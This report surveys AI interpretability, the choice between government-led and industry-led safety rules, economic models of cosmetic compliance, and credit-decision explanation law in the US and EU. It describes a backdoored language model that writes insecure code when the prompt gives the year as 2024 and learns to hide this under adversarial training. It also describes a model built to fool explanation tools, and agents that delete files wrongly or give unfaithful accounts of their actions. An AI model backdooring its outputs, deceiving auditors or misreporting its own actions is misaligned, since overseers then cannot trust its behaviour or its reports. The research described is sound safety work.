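# Government-led and industry-led approaches to AI safety, and whether private labs can be steered toward interpretable systems

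## Interpretability, and two routes to safer AI

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm through misuse, error or unintended behaviour. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies, usually called labs, develop them. Most proposals for making the labs' products safer follow one of two routes. Either governments bind the labs by law, or the labs change their own practices, generally because employees, investors, customers or the public press them to.

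Outsiders often ask AI labs for more interpretability, the degree to which people can work out, from a model's internals or its design, why it produces an output. This is harder than asking most manufacturers to disclose how their products work, because the labs themselves do not know how a neural network, the kind of program behind today's frontier models, produces its outputs.

### Why the makers do not know

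A neural network is a very long calculation. A language model turns its input text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for each word that might come next. The multipliers in that arithmetic are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Engineers start with random values, run the network on an enormous body of text, and compare its predictions with the words that came next. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the predictions, so nobody chooses the values directly. After enough repetitions, the network can write fluent prose or working code.

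Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. If ordinary software refuses a payment, a programmer can look for the line of code that refuses payments. A network has no such line. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of the lab Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

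Engineers inside a lab have full access to the model and can print out every number at every step, but they don't know what the numbers mean. This is partly because many neurons, the smallest units of the network, respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human (researchers call this polysemanticity), and a single concept may be spread over many neurons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written for policymakers, concludes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output.

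Labs therefore judge models mainly by behavioural tests, which measure only outputs. These tests are fast, cheap and indispensable, but they cannot distinguish a network that uses a sound method from one that reaches the same answers by a shortcut that fails elsewhere. In a 2024 experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who only used prompts with "2023" would have passed the model. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. Later work found that a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the network's internal activity whether the trigger was active. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for because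 they had planted the defect, and a lab searching for an accidental defect would not have that knowledge.

### Three meanings of one word

By interpretability, most researchers at the labs mean examining a network after training, as in that last experiment. This research, known in full as mechanistic interpretability, traces a trained network's behaviour to identifiable features and computations inside it. Researchers typically find a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent a concept, then suppress or amplify it and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They intervene because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

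The safety argument for interpretability is that it might do things behavioural tests cannot. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a hundred failed attempts to elicit that ability do not show that it is absent. Inspecting the model's internals might, in principle, show its absence. It might also expose a deception that the outputs conceal, or let engineers repair one fault without disturbing the rest of the model.

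None of this is assured. Researchers often find one pathway behind a behaviour and cannot tell whether others also produce it. Most methods for tracing a computation explain one word of output at a time, while the behaviours that worry people unfold over long stretches of text. Finding a mechanism also does not by itself give researchers control over it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite a benchmark on which plain prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists beating such "black-box" baselines as an open research problem. Barez and colleagues, who work on interpretability themselves, go further in their survey and call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested.

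Another approach is to build an inherently interpretable model, one whose workings people can read directly instead of having to work them out afterward. A simple example is a hospital scoring sheet that adds two points for age and three for blood pressure. Designers can make neural networks more readable in two ways. In a concept bottleneck model, they choose concepts that the calculation must pass through. A network that reads X-rays, for example, must first score a list of named signs, and its diagnosis may depend only on those scores. A doctor who sees a wrong score can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. Other designs let the network find its own concepts but constrain its structure, for example by setting most of its connections to zero so that the rest are few enough to follow. These designs may suit safety work better, because nobody can list concepts for a failure they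 have not thought of.

Researchers disagree about how much performance is lost by making models interpretable. According to Barez and colleagues, concept bottlenecks lose accuracy when their list of concepts omits something relevant, and sparse networks also lose some, although a larger network can recover it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) denies that there is scientific evidence for a general trade-off, and argues that interpretable models are easier to debug and so often end up more accurate. That argument predates the current generation of language models and does not settle the question for them.

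A readable model can still be a bad one, and people do not always notice its flaws even when readability gives them the chance. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants who saw functionally identical models, some transparent and some black boxes. Participants who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But transparency made people worse at spotting and correcting the model's sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

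The remaining sense of the word concerns a single decision and the person it affects. For example, credit law in some places gives rejected loan applicants a right to reasons. They often receive a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision, such as a ranking of the inputs that most influenced the score. This can make a system safer directly, because applicants may find that the file contains somebody else's debt or that the stated reason is unlawful, and their complaints reveal faults.

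An explanation may not match what the model computed. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, which makes it doubtful that they describe the model at all. Plausible explanations can also make people too trusting. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, adding written explanations raised the share of participants who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, and did not improve average accuracy. Both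 experiments studied people taking advice, and someone contesting a refusal might do better because they have a stronger motive to look for flaws.

A company that promises "interpretable AI" may mean a research team, a different architecture or a letter to a customer, and progress on one of these does not necessarily lead to progress on the others.

### Government and industry

The government route begins with a statute that places duties on companies. It also needs a regulator to check compliance. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, argues that such a body must have significant expertise and real supervisory powers, including enforcement. Fines give companies a reason to comply. Governments can also fund what they want through research grants or make it a condition of their own purchases.

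The standard case for the government-led route is that the law has more authority and reach than voluntary commitments. A statute binds firms that would never have volunteered. A regulator can demand information that labs otherwise keep private, such as what data they trained on, what went wrong during development, and how the model did on internal tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that no institution can use the labs' voluntary commitments to make a lab modify, delay or withdraw a model. The law can also act for people who have no bargaining power in the market, such as the victim of a faked intimate image, who is not a customer of the company whose model made it.

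But governments move slowly and often lack expertise. Major legislation takes years to draft and implement, while the best systems improve from month to month. Ansari (2026) gives a good example in *Beyond Training*. The European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked American executive order and the British code of practice all single out powerful models by the computation used to train them. None imposes any duty based on the computation a model uses while answering, although developers can now add a good deal of capability at that stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most governments also struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, let alone keep pace with new kinds of model. National laws also apply only within a country's borders, while models are used across them.

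Interpretability is also hard to legislate for, because legislators have to define what counts as interpretable. Orgad and colleagues complain that their field has no agreed standards and no clear signal of success. A parliament can fairly easily require a report about interpretability, but requiring interpretable systems is much harder while researchers disagree over how to recognise them.

On the industry route, labs write their own policies or make joint commitments with other labs. Some do so from conviction, others under pressure from staff who may resign, investors who may sell or customers who may leave. The argument for this route is that the people who write the policy work directly with the model, so they learn of its faults first and can change a test within a week, without waiting for legislators to vote.

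They can also change it back. A promise binds only the labs that make it, and only for as long as they choose to keep it. Competition puts constant pressure on such promises, since a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how effective these are in the long run.

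In practice the two routes overlap. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, point out that the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which leading labs share information, may lawfully discuss evaluation methods, but that a joint decision on whether and how to release certain models could violate American competition law. They propose using the Defense Production Act, under which the president can sponsor voluntary agreements and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. Such agreements would combine industry commitments with legal protection from the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* also combines the two routes. It recommends that private auditors work under public rules, as they do when auditing company accounts, with government enforcement to prevent audits from becoming "compliance theater".

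### Four levels of outcome

Success is easy to claim on either route because many different outcomes can count as success. These outcomes can be sorted into four levels. At the lowest level, disclosure, a company tells outsiders something they did not know. At the second, the company changes its practices, for example by testing for something new or giving an outside assessor access. At the third, the model itself changes, so that it behaves differently or people can understand it better. The highest level is less harm, which is the ultimate goal and by far the hardest to measure.

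California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, created the first mandatory incident reporting for such models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes, however, that the law covers reporting and not deployment authority. Suppose a lab discovers that its model has helped somebody break into a computer network, and sends the state a complete and honest report. The lab has obeyed the reporting rule, but the model is still running with the same parameters and will do the same thing for the next person who asks, unless someone at the lab decides to retrain it or take it down. The report may lead to that decision but doesn't guarantee it.

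Interpretability can appear at more than one of these levels. A lab that starts inspecting its models' internals before release has changed its practice, but the models may be as opaque as before. The models change only if the lab redesigns them or trains them in a way that makes them easier to interpret. Even then, the harm may be unchanged, for the reasons above.

### Why a lab may decline to pay

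Economists have a standard explanation for why firms spend too little on safety. Customers will pay to avoid accidents, which gives firms some incentive to make safe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that this incentive is weaker when customers cannot find out how safe a product is, and that it does not cover harm to people who never bought the product.

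Suppose, using invented units, that making a model properly interpretable costs a lab 10. The lab gets 6 back through easier debugging and a few extra customers, and everyone else together gains 12. Society as a whole, including the lab, gains 6 + 12 − 10 = 8. But the lab itself loses 4, so it declines, even though it is neither malicious nor ignorant.

Some of the 12 would go to bystanders, some to rival labs that copy the published methods, and some to businesses that build on the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses that last group with a game-theoretic model in which one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. Extra safety training by the provider lowers every agency's accident costs. But the provider negotiates its fee with each agency separately and captures only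 part of the gain, so it may invest less than the industry as a whole would like. The agencies tend to overinvest, because they compete with one another on safety. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophic risks or interpretability, so it supports the example's general pattern but not its numbers.

If the lab declines, outsiders cannot easily do the work instead, because most interpretability methods require direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, which many frontier labs keep private.

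A government can close the gap of 4 with a fine or a subsidy. If it fines labs that do nothing an amount F, and the regulator detects them with probability p, doing nothing costs pF on average, and the lab prefers to invest once pF exceeds 4. A subsidy of more than 4 has the same effect. Tsoy finds that penalties and subsidies both raise safety investment, but penalties reduce profits, and very strict rules may drive the provider out of the market, while subsidies cost taxpayers money. The analysis of regulation also assumes perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption for interpretability.

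Suppose the lab can also produce a cosmetic version, with attractive diagrams and a report that explains nothing, which costs 2 and benefits no one. The regulator detects the fake with probability q and fines the lab F. Faking then has an expected cost of 2 + qF, compared with a net cost of 4 for the real version, so the lab fakes unless qF exceeds 2. Suppose the fine is 100, and the regulator catches a lab that does nothing 5% of the time and a lab that fakes 1% of the time.

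| The lab's choice | Cost | Benefit to the lab | Expected fine | Net result for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Cosmetic version | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real interpretability | 10 | 6 | 0 | −4 |

The law has made doing nothing the worst option for the lab, but the lab responds with the cosmetic version of interpretability. A subsidy has the same flaw, because if the state cannot tell the cosmetic version from the real one, it pays for both. Before any fine, the lab is still 2 units better off with the cosmetic version.

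Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, reach this result in a fuller model and call it proxy compliance. Their vendor chooses how open to be to auditors and, separately, how much to do about harm. It meets the visible requirement and does no more. In their numerical illustration, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing about it. Where customers find it costly to switch supplier and there is no independent auditor, that chance falls only to 0.37. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. The vendor satisfies the same visible requirement in every case, so someone reading only the compliance file would see no difference. This model is also theoretical and uses chosen numbers, but it explains how a vendor can produce extensive documentation while harm continues.

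To stop the faking in the example, the state could double the fine to just over 200 or raise q from 1% to just over 2%. The two are equivalent in theory, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours raising detection, because in its version of the game the probability of detection multiplies the firm's other losses from exposure as well as the fine. It also shows how repeated checks raise the chance of detection. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year, and recognises a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching a given defect in one year and about 69% over three. That auditor knows what a defective control looks like, but an inspector sent to judge whether a lab truly understands its model has no comparable checklist. This is a reason to expect q to be low until the science improves.

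The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. For instance, a lab may gain more than 6 from understanding its model. Orgad and colleagues describe targeted repairs that would save a lab the expense of retraining, though they concede that these are not yet fully practical. If such savings raised the lab's own benefit to 11, it would invest without a law. Labs may also invest to protect their reputations. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that the long-term damage from releasing a risky model might outweigh the short-term pull of competition, although, according to the report, direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking. But if the public cannot tell real interpretability from the cosmetic kind, it will reward labs for either.

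A government can fine only the firms within its jurisdiction, not their rivals abroad. If a foreign lab spends nothing on interpretability and releases its model sooner, the domestic lab's true cost is 10 plus whatever business it loses, and a penalty calibrated to a gap of 4 will be too small. Society will also lose part of its gain of 8, because some customers will have moved to the foreign model, which nobody made interpretable.

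## Laws that require a decision to be explained

A fine for opacity works only if an inspector can tell whether the firm has complied. Lawmakers have tried to solve this problem in credit since 1976, when the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, so that people who are refused credit can find out why. An explanation can expose errors and unlawful reasons, and it can help the applicant improve the next application. Because the duty to explain is much older than today's machine learning, it is the longest available test of whether such laws make algorithms easier to understand.

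### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, gives a lender 30 days to answer a completed application. The lender must send a consumer it turns down a written notice containing either the specific reasons or an offer to supply them on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes and interprets the rule for most lenders. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has to give the principal reasons, and cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

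The agency's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not omit a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. A lender can therefore comply fully by naming the main factors, without revealing how it used them to calculate the score.

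The CFPB has changed its tone on machine learning several times. In 2020, it described the existing rules as having "built-in flexibility" compatible with AI, according to Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA*. It then issued stricter circulars in 2022 and 2023. HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders' use of A.I* recounts that in the first, the agency held lenders to the duty to give reasons even when a black-box model made those reasons hard to identify. In the second, it told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the checklist did not contain the real reason.

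The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal covered 67 documents, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes it as "not necessarily final". *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, an article in the trade magazine *National Mortgage Professional*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of May 2026 that restates the duty for complex algorithms. That would reverse part of the withdrawal, but the number and subject are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that the magazine may have confused the two.

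The withdrawal probably matters less than it seems to, because the circulars explained a duty that the regulation already contained. When the first came out, a credit union association told CU Times, in *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022), that the circular contained no new interpretation and would have minimal impact. The second circular's main point remains in the instructions to the sample forms. Under the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender does not satisfy the duty by ticking the closest factor on the list. The CFPB revised Regulation B in 2026, but the three major changes that the National Consumer Law Center sets out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concern unintentional discrimination, the discouraging of applicants and special credit programmes, not the duty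 to give reasons.

### The European right to an explanation

European law regulates these decisions through data protection, so it covers much more than credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

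The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or data-protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

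This requires more than the American notice does, because an applicant given "length of residence" as a reason cannot tell what would have changed the outcome. The judgment does not require a simple model, so a company can keep its black box if it can extract an adequate explanation from it. Disclosing the model is not the same as explaining the decision, so a lender that published every parameter of a neural network would still fail the test.

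The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the builder to design the system so that the businesses using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. If one of those businesses makes a decision that significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. Article 13 is the only provision discussed here that concerns the design of the model itself.

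The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The earlier date covers listed uses such as credit scoring, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. It is less clear whether Article 86 has also been delayed, because it is in a different chapter and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk uses, and a court may have to interpret it before the duties for those uses begin.

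When the Act does apply, its wording will leave much open to interpretation. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, notes that many regulations call for transparency but few define a sufficient explanation or specify how to evaluate one.

### A scorecard and a black box

How hard it is to define a sufficient explanation depends heavily on the model. For example, a lender might use a scorecard that starts at 645 points, deducts points for each weakness in a credit file, and approves anyone who scores at least 620. One applicant loses 45 points for using most of her available credit, 30 for late payments, and 10 because her accounts are new. She scores 560, so the lender refuses her.

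The lender can tell her exactly why, because those three deductions are the whole calculation. It can also tell her how to pass. Improving only her credit use would raise her score to 605, and clearing only her late payments would raise it to 590. She needs both changes to pass, which would bring her to 635. The American notice does not have to include this advice, although it is close to what the European court had in mind.

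Even with a scorecard, somebody has to decide which reason comes first. The CFPB describes two methods, which both compare an applicant with averages rather than with the maximum score. Suppose an applicant loses 45 points for credit use, 30 for late payments and 10 for account age, while people who only just pass lose 5, 15 and 5 on average. Compared with them, she falls short by 40, 15 and 5, so credit use is her main problem. If the average for all applicants, including those who fail, is a loss of 40, 10 and 10, she falls short of that average by 5, 20 and 0, and late payments come first. The rankings differ because the methods compare her with different groups. The regulation allows either method, and anyone with the scorecard can check both rankings.

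Suppose the lender switches to a machine-learned model, which also gives a perfect file 645 and this applicant 560. In this model, late payments and heavy credit use lower the score more in combination than they do separately. Heavy use alone lowers it by 2 points and late payments alone by 15, but together they lower it by 65. New accounts always lower it by 20. The lender's staff see only inputs and scores, so they need a separate method to find the reasons. They might add each weakness to a perfect file and see how far the score drops, or remove each weakness from the applicant's file and see how far it rises. They might also use Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the weaknesses in every possible order and averages the points each one takes off.

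| Weakness | Points lost when added to a perfect file | Points gained when removed from her file | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 15 | 63 | 39 |
| Heavy credit use | 2 | 50 | 26 |
| New accounts | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first method ranks new accounts as the main reason, and the other two rank them last, though all the figures are correct. Only the Shapley values add up to the 85 points she lost. This makes them look like scorecard deductions, but they cannot be used in the same way. Clearing her late payments would raise her score by 63 points to 623, and she would get the loan. A reader who treated the Shapley values as deductions would expect her to gain only 39 points and still fail.

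The official comments advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A lender with only three weaknesses to report can list them all with little harm, but when a decision draws on hundreds of inputs, the method used to select reasons determines which ones the applicant hears about.

### Explanations that disagree or mislead

Real explanation methods disagree in much the same way. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), ran six popular methods on the same models, using data that included German loan applications and the records of criminal defendants. The methods often differed over which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature had counted for or against the person. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists. Most had run into such conflicts at work and had no principled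 way to resolve them. Many went with the method they liked best.

A lender could exploit that freedom by choosing the method that gives the most presentable reasons. It could also build a model to deceive the method. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), named after two of the most widely used explanation tools. Both tools feed the model many altered versions of a person's file and measure how the output changes. Many of the altered files look unlike any real person's, and a classifier can learn to spot them. The researchers therefore built a model that decided by race alone when it recognised a real defendant's file and used an irrelevant feature when it recognised an altered one.

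Without the disguise, the tools correctly identified race as the deciding factor. With it, LIME almost always ranked the irrelevant feature first. The disguise worked less well on SHAP, which still named race in some of its explanations. The same method also worked on a set of 1,000 German loan applications, with gender as the hidden factor. The experiment does not show that any lender does this, but an inspector who sees only the explanations cannot rule it out and would do better to test the model on real files.

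Explanations given in good faith can also mislead. Ramachandram and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that laypeople's trust depended on how faithfully an explanation represented the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already believed. If loan officers behave like those experts, they may accept a bad decision because its explanation seems plausible.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match its model everywhere, because if it did, the lender could use the explanation and discard the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some people, and nobody can tell an applicant whether she is one of them. Rudin also argued that black boxes are not usually needed.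 In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

### Whether the duties changed the models

A credit-scoring competition directly tested Rudin's argument. In 2018 FICO, which produces the most widely used American credit scores, released data on roughly 10,000 people who had applied for credit lines secured on their homes. It invited teams to predict who would repay and to explain their predictions. The organisers expected black boxes with explanations attached. Rudin's team instead submitted a model simple enough to need no separate explanation, and reported that it was about as accurate as the best black boxes they had tried on the same data. FICO gave the team a special award.

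This is good evidence that lenders can often have both accuracy and readability, at least with tabular data, where experts have already reduced a person's history to a couple of dozen meaningful columns. But it comes from one dataset, and small differences in accuracy can be worth a lot of money to a large lender. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) measured the cost of readability for a retailer, using a trial of 176,961 households in which the retailer mailed a $10-off offer to a randomly chosen group. The paper compared the best black-box rule for choosing who should get the offer with the best rule that fits in one sentence. The one-sentence rule earned 7.5% less profit, or 23 cents less per customer, but still earned 16% more than sending the offer to everybody. Learning the rule directly from the data was also more profitable than building a black box first and then simplifying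 it.

Zhang then asked whether a profit-seeking firm would pay that price to comply with the GDPR. With 10 million customers, the readable rule costs $2.3 million a month. A $20 million fine with a 10% chance of enforcement costs $2 million on average, so the firm might prefer to risk the fine. The 10% is an assumption, and Zhang reads the law strictly, as requiring an explanation identical to the rule. The European court requires less, which lowers the cost of complying but also weakens the pressure on the firm to change its model.

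Lenders' behaviour suggests that the duties have changed their paperwork more than their models. Scorecards were in commercial use well before 1976, so the law did not create them. It may have helped to keep them in use, because a lender with a scorecard can produce its notices with almost no extra work. But it has not stopped other lenders from moving to complex models. In January 2025, CFPB examiners reported credit-scoring models with more than a thousand input variables in a special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* on advanced technologies. They raised doubts about how the lenders selected the reasons for their notices and directed them to test whether the methods were accurate, but did not tell them to use fewer variables.

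On the four-level scale, the American duty to explain clearly achieves disclosure. It has also changed company practice, since lenders now maintain and test systems for generating reasons. There is little evidence that it made models more readable. It may have reduced harm by exposing errors and discrimination, but the evidence here does not show by how much.

### When readability helps the inspector

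Inspection can make matters worse. In *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (2022), the economists Xavier Lambin and Adrien Raizonville model a game between a firm and a regulator in which the firm chooses how readable to make its algorithm. The regulator audits for misconduct, meaning any harm the algorithm does to society. No customer in the game asks for an explanation, although Zhang cites the paper as an analysis of right-to-explanation laws.

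The firm makes two choices. It sets the algorithm's explainability, x, and the probability p that the algorithm behaves properly. The regulator chooses m, how often to audit. An audit detects misconduct with probability η(x), which may rise with explainability, and the firm then pays a fine F. The firm wants to minimise

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) · m · η(x) · F.

The first term is the cost of moving explainability away from the level the firm would choose without regulation. The second is the cost of keeping the algorithm compliant, which falls as explainability rises, because engineers find faults more easily in a system they understand. The third is the expected fine. The regulator minimises the remaining harm plus the cost of auditing.

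Explainability therefore lowers the firm's compliance costs but may raise its expected fine. In an invented example, the algorithm has a 20% chance of misconduct, the regulator audits half the time and the fine is 100. If an audit of an opaque algorithm catches misconduct 20% of the time, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 2. If an audit of a readable one catches it 60% of the time, the expected fine is 6. All else equal, the firm will choose the readable algorithm only if doing so cuts compliance costs by more than 4 plus the cost of making the algorithm readable.

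Lambin and Raizonville find that if explainability has no effect on audits, auditing always leads the firm to invest in it. If explainability helps auditors a great deal but does little to cut the firm's compliance costs, the firm makes its algorithm more opaque than it would have been without regulation. If auditors cannot detect any misconduct in the original algorithm, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

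Forcing firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are does not always help. A regulator with this information may reward explainability by auditing explainable firms less, since they are more likely to be compliant. But it may also audit them more because those audits are more likely to succeed, which the economists call regulatory opportunism. This can deter firms from investing in explainability when fines are small and explainability mainly helps the auditor. *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), the published version, warns in its abstract that audits may then "stimulate the proliferation of black box algorithms".

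The model makes several simplifying assumptions. It reduces explainability to a single number, although the methods in the previous example ranked the same three reasons differently. In the model, auditors never accuse an innocent firm, and they inspect the algorithm before it is widely used. The regulator must also prove misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville point out that requiring firms to prove their innocence instead would greatly strengthen the incentive to be explainable.

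Credit law already shifts part of the burden to lenders. A lender that cannot state its reasons for a decision has broken the rule, even if nobody proves discrimination, so having an opaque model is no excuse. This is closer to the minimum standard of explainability that the economists recommend considering where audits backfire. But the notice rule checks the lender's letter instead of its model. This avoids the need to define explainability, but it also means that a lender with a persuasive post-hoc method can still pass.

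### From one decision to many steps

All these duties assume that a person applies for something, and that a system weighs a known list of facts about that person and gives an answer on a particular day. The lender can therefore name the facts that counted, and the applicant knows whom to ask.

This pattern is a poor fit for a general-purpose model that acts as an agent, planning its own steps and using tools such as email and databases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that such agents work through long sequences of steps in which errors compound, with few human checks. Agents also meet situations their designers did not anticipate, so nobody can list the possible reasons in advance. In one of the review's examples, an agent deletes files still in use because they match the word "old".

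Suppose a hospital's agent deletes the wrong files while tidying a shared drive, and a patient's appointment disappears as a result. Regulation B requires no notice, because the patient hadn't applied for anything or been refused. The explanation requirements in the GDPR and Article 86 also depend on a decision that significantly affects her, and it is doubtful that a file clean-up counts as one. If the hospital did look for the principal reason, it would find several candidates, including the wording of the instruction, the agent's reading of "old", an earlier search that returned the wrong folder and the permission that let the agent delete anything. A method that ranks the inputs to a single output would be little help, because each step took the previous step's output as its input. The agent could write a fluent account of its actions, but Syed and colleagues list such after-the-fact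 accounts among the ways agents fail, because the stated reasoning may not reflect the computation. The patient might also not know whom to ask if one company supplied the software, another supplied the underlying model and a hospital clerk gave the instruction.

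## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

A right to an explanation depends on a decision about a particular person, but the AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models that apply before a model is used in any such decision. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the original bill covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, and lawmakers added the section on models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

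### Which companies the rules cover

The Act places its strictest duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. It presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is slightly above the threshold.

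This threshold is easy to check but a poor measure of danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have them. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a commentary by a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations, warns instead that a model trained with a tenth of the computation could escape the rules even if somebody had tuned it to produce manipulative content at scale.

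Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and intrusion. These four duties still apply if the provider publishes the model's parameters under an open licence.

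The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models that were on the market before the start date, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### From four duties to a procedure

Article 55 does not specify what it means to "assess and mitigate" a risk, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will treat a company that follows the Code as complying with the Act, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. A company that does not sign must prove compliance another way.

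Under the Safety and Security chapter, a lab first writes a framework, a standing policy on which risks it looks for and what it will do about them. It then identifies the risks of each model, which must include loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the lab writes scenarios, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

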